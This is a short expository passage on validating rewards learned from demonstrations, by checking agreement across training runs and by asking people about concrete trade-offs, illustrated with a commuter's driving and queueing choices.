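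**Agreement across runs** shows how much the learned reward depends on a particular training run. Researchers can train from different random starting points and compare the final rewards, after removing differences in shaping and scale as Skalse and Abate's measure does. If the rewards still differ, at least some of them reflect more than the expert's aims. But agreement doesn't prove that the rewards are correct, because runs that share a wrong discount factor can all make the same error.

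Asking people directly can reveal errors that no test of behaviour can. For example, a person can say whether a reward or its reverse describes their aims. Relying on their answer is itself a normative assumption, though a fairly mild one.

The questions should be about specific trade-offs. If $w$ is 0.55, the commuter should be willing to drive five extra minutes to avoid ten minutes of queueing, but not six. The observer can also show people what a machine would do with the inferred reward and ask whether they prefer it to what they did. The driver who forgets about the bridge would reject a plan to drive to the river every Friday. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions alone can change what people say about their values, so the observer should ask in several ways and check whether the answers agree.
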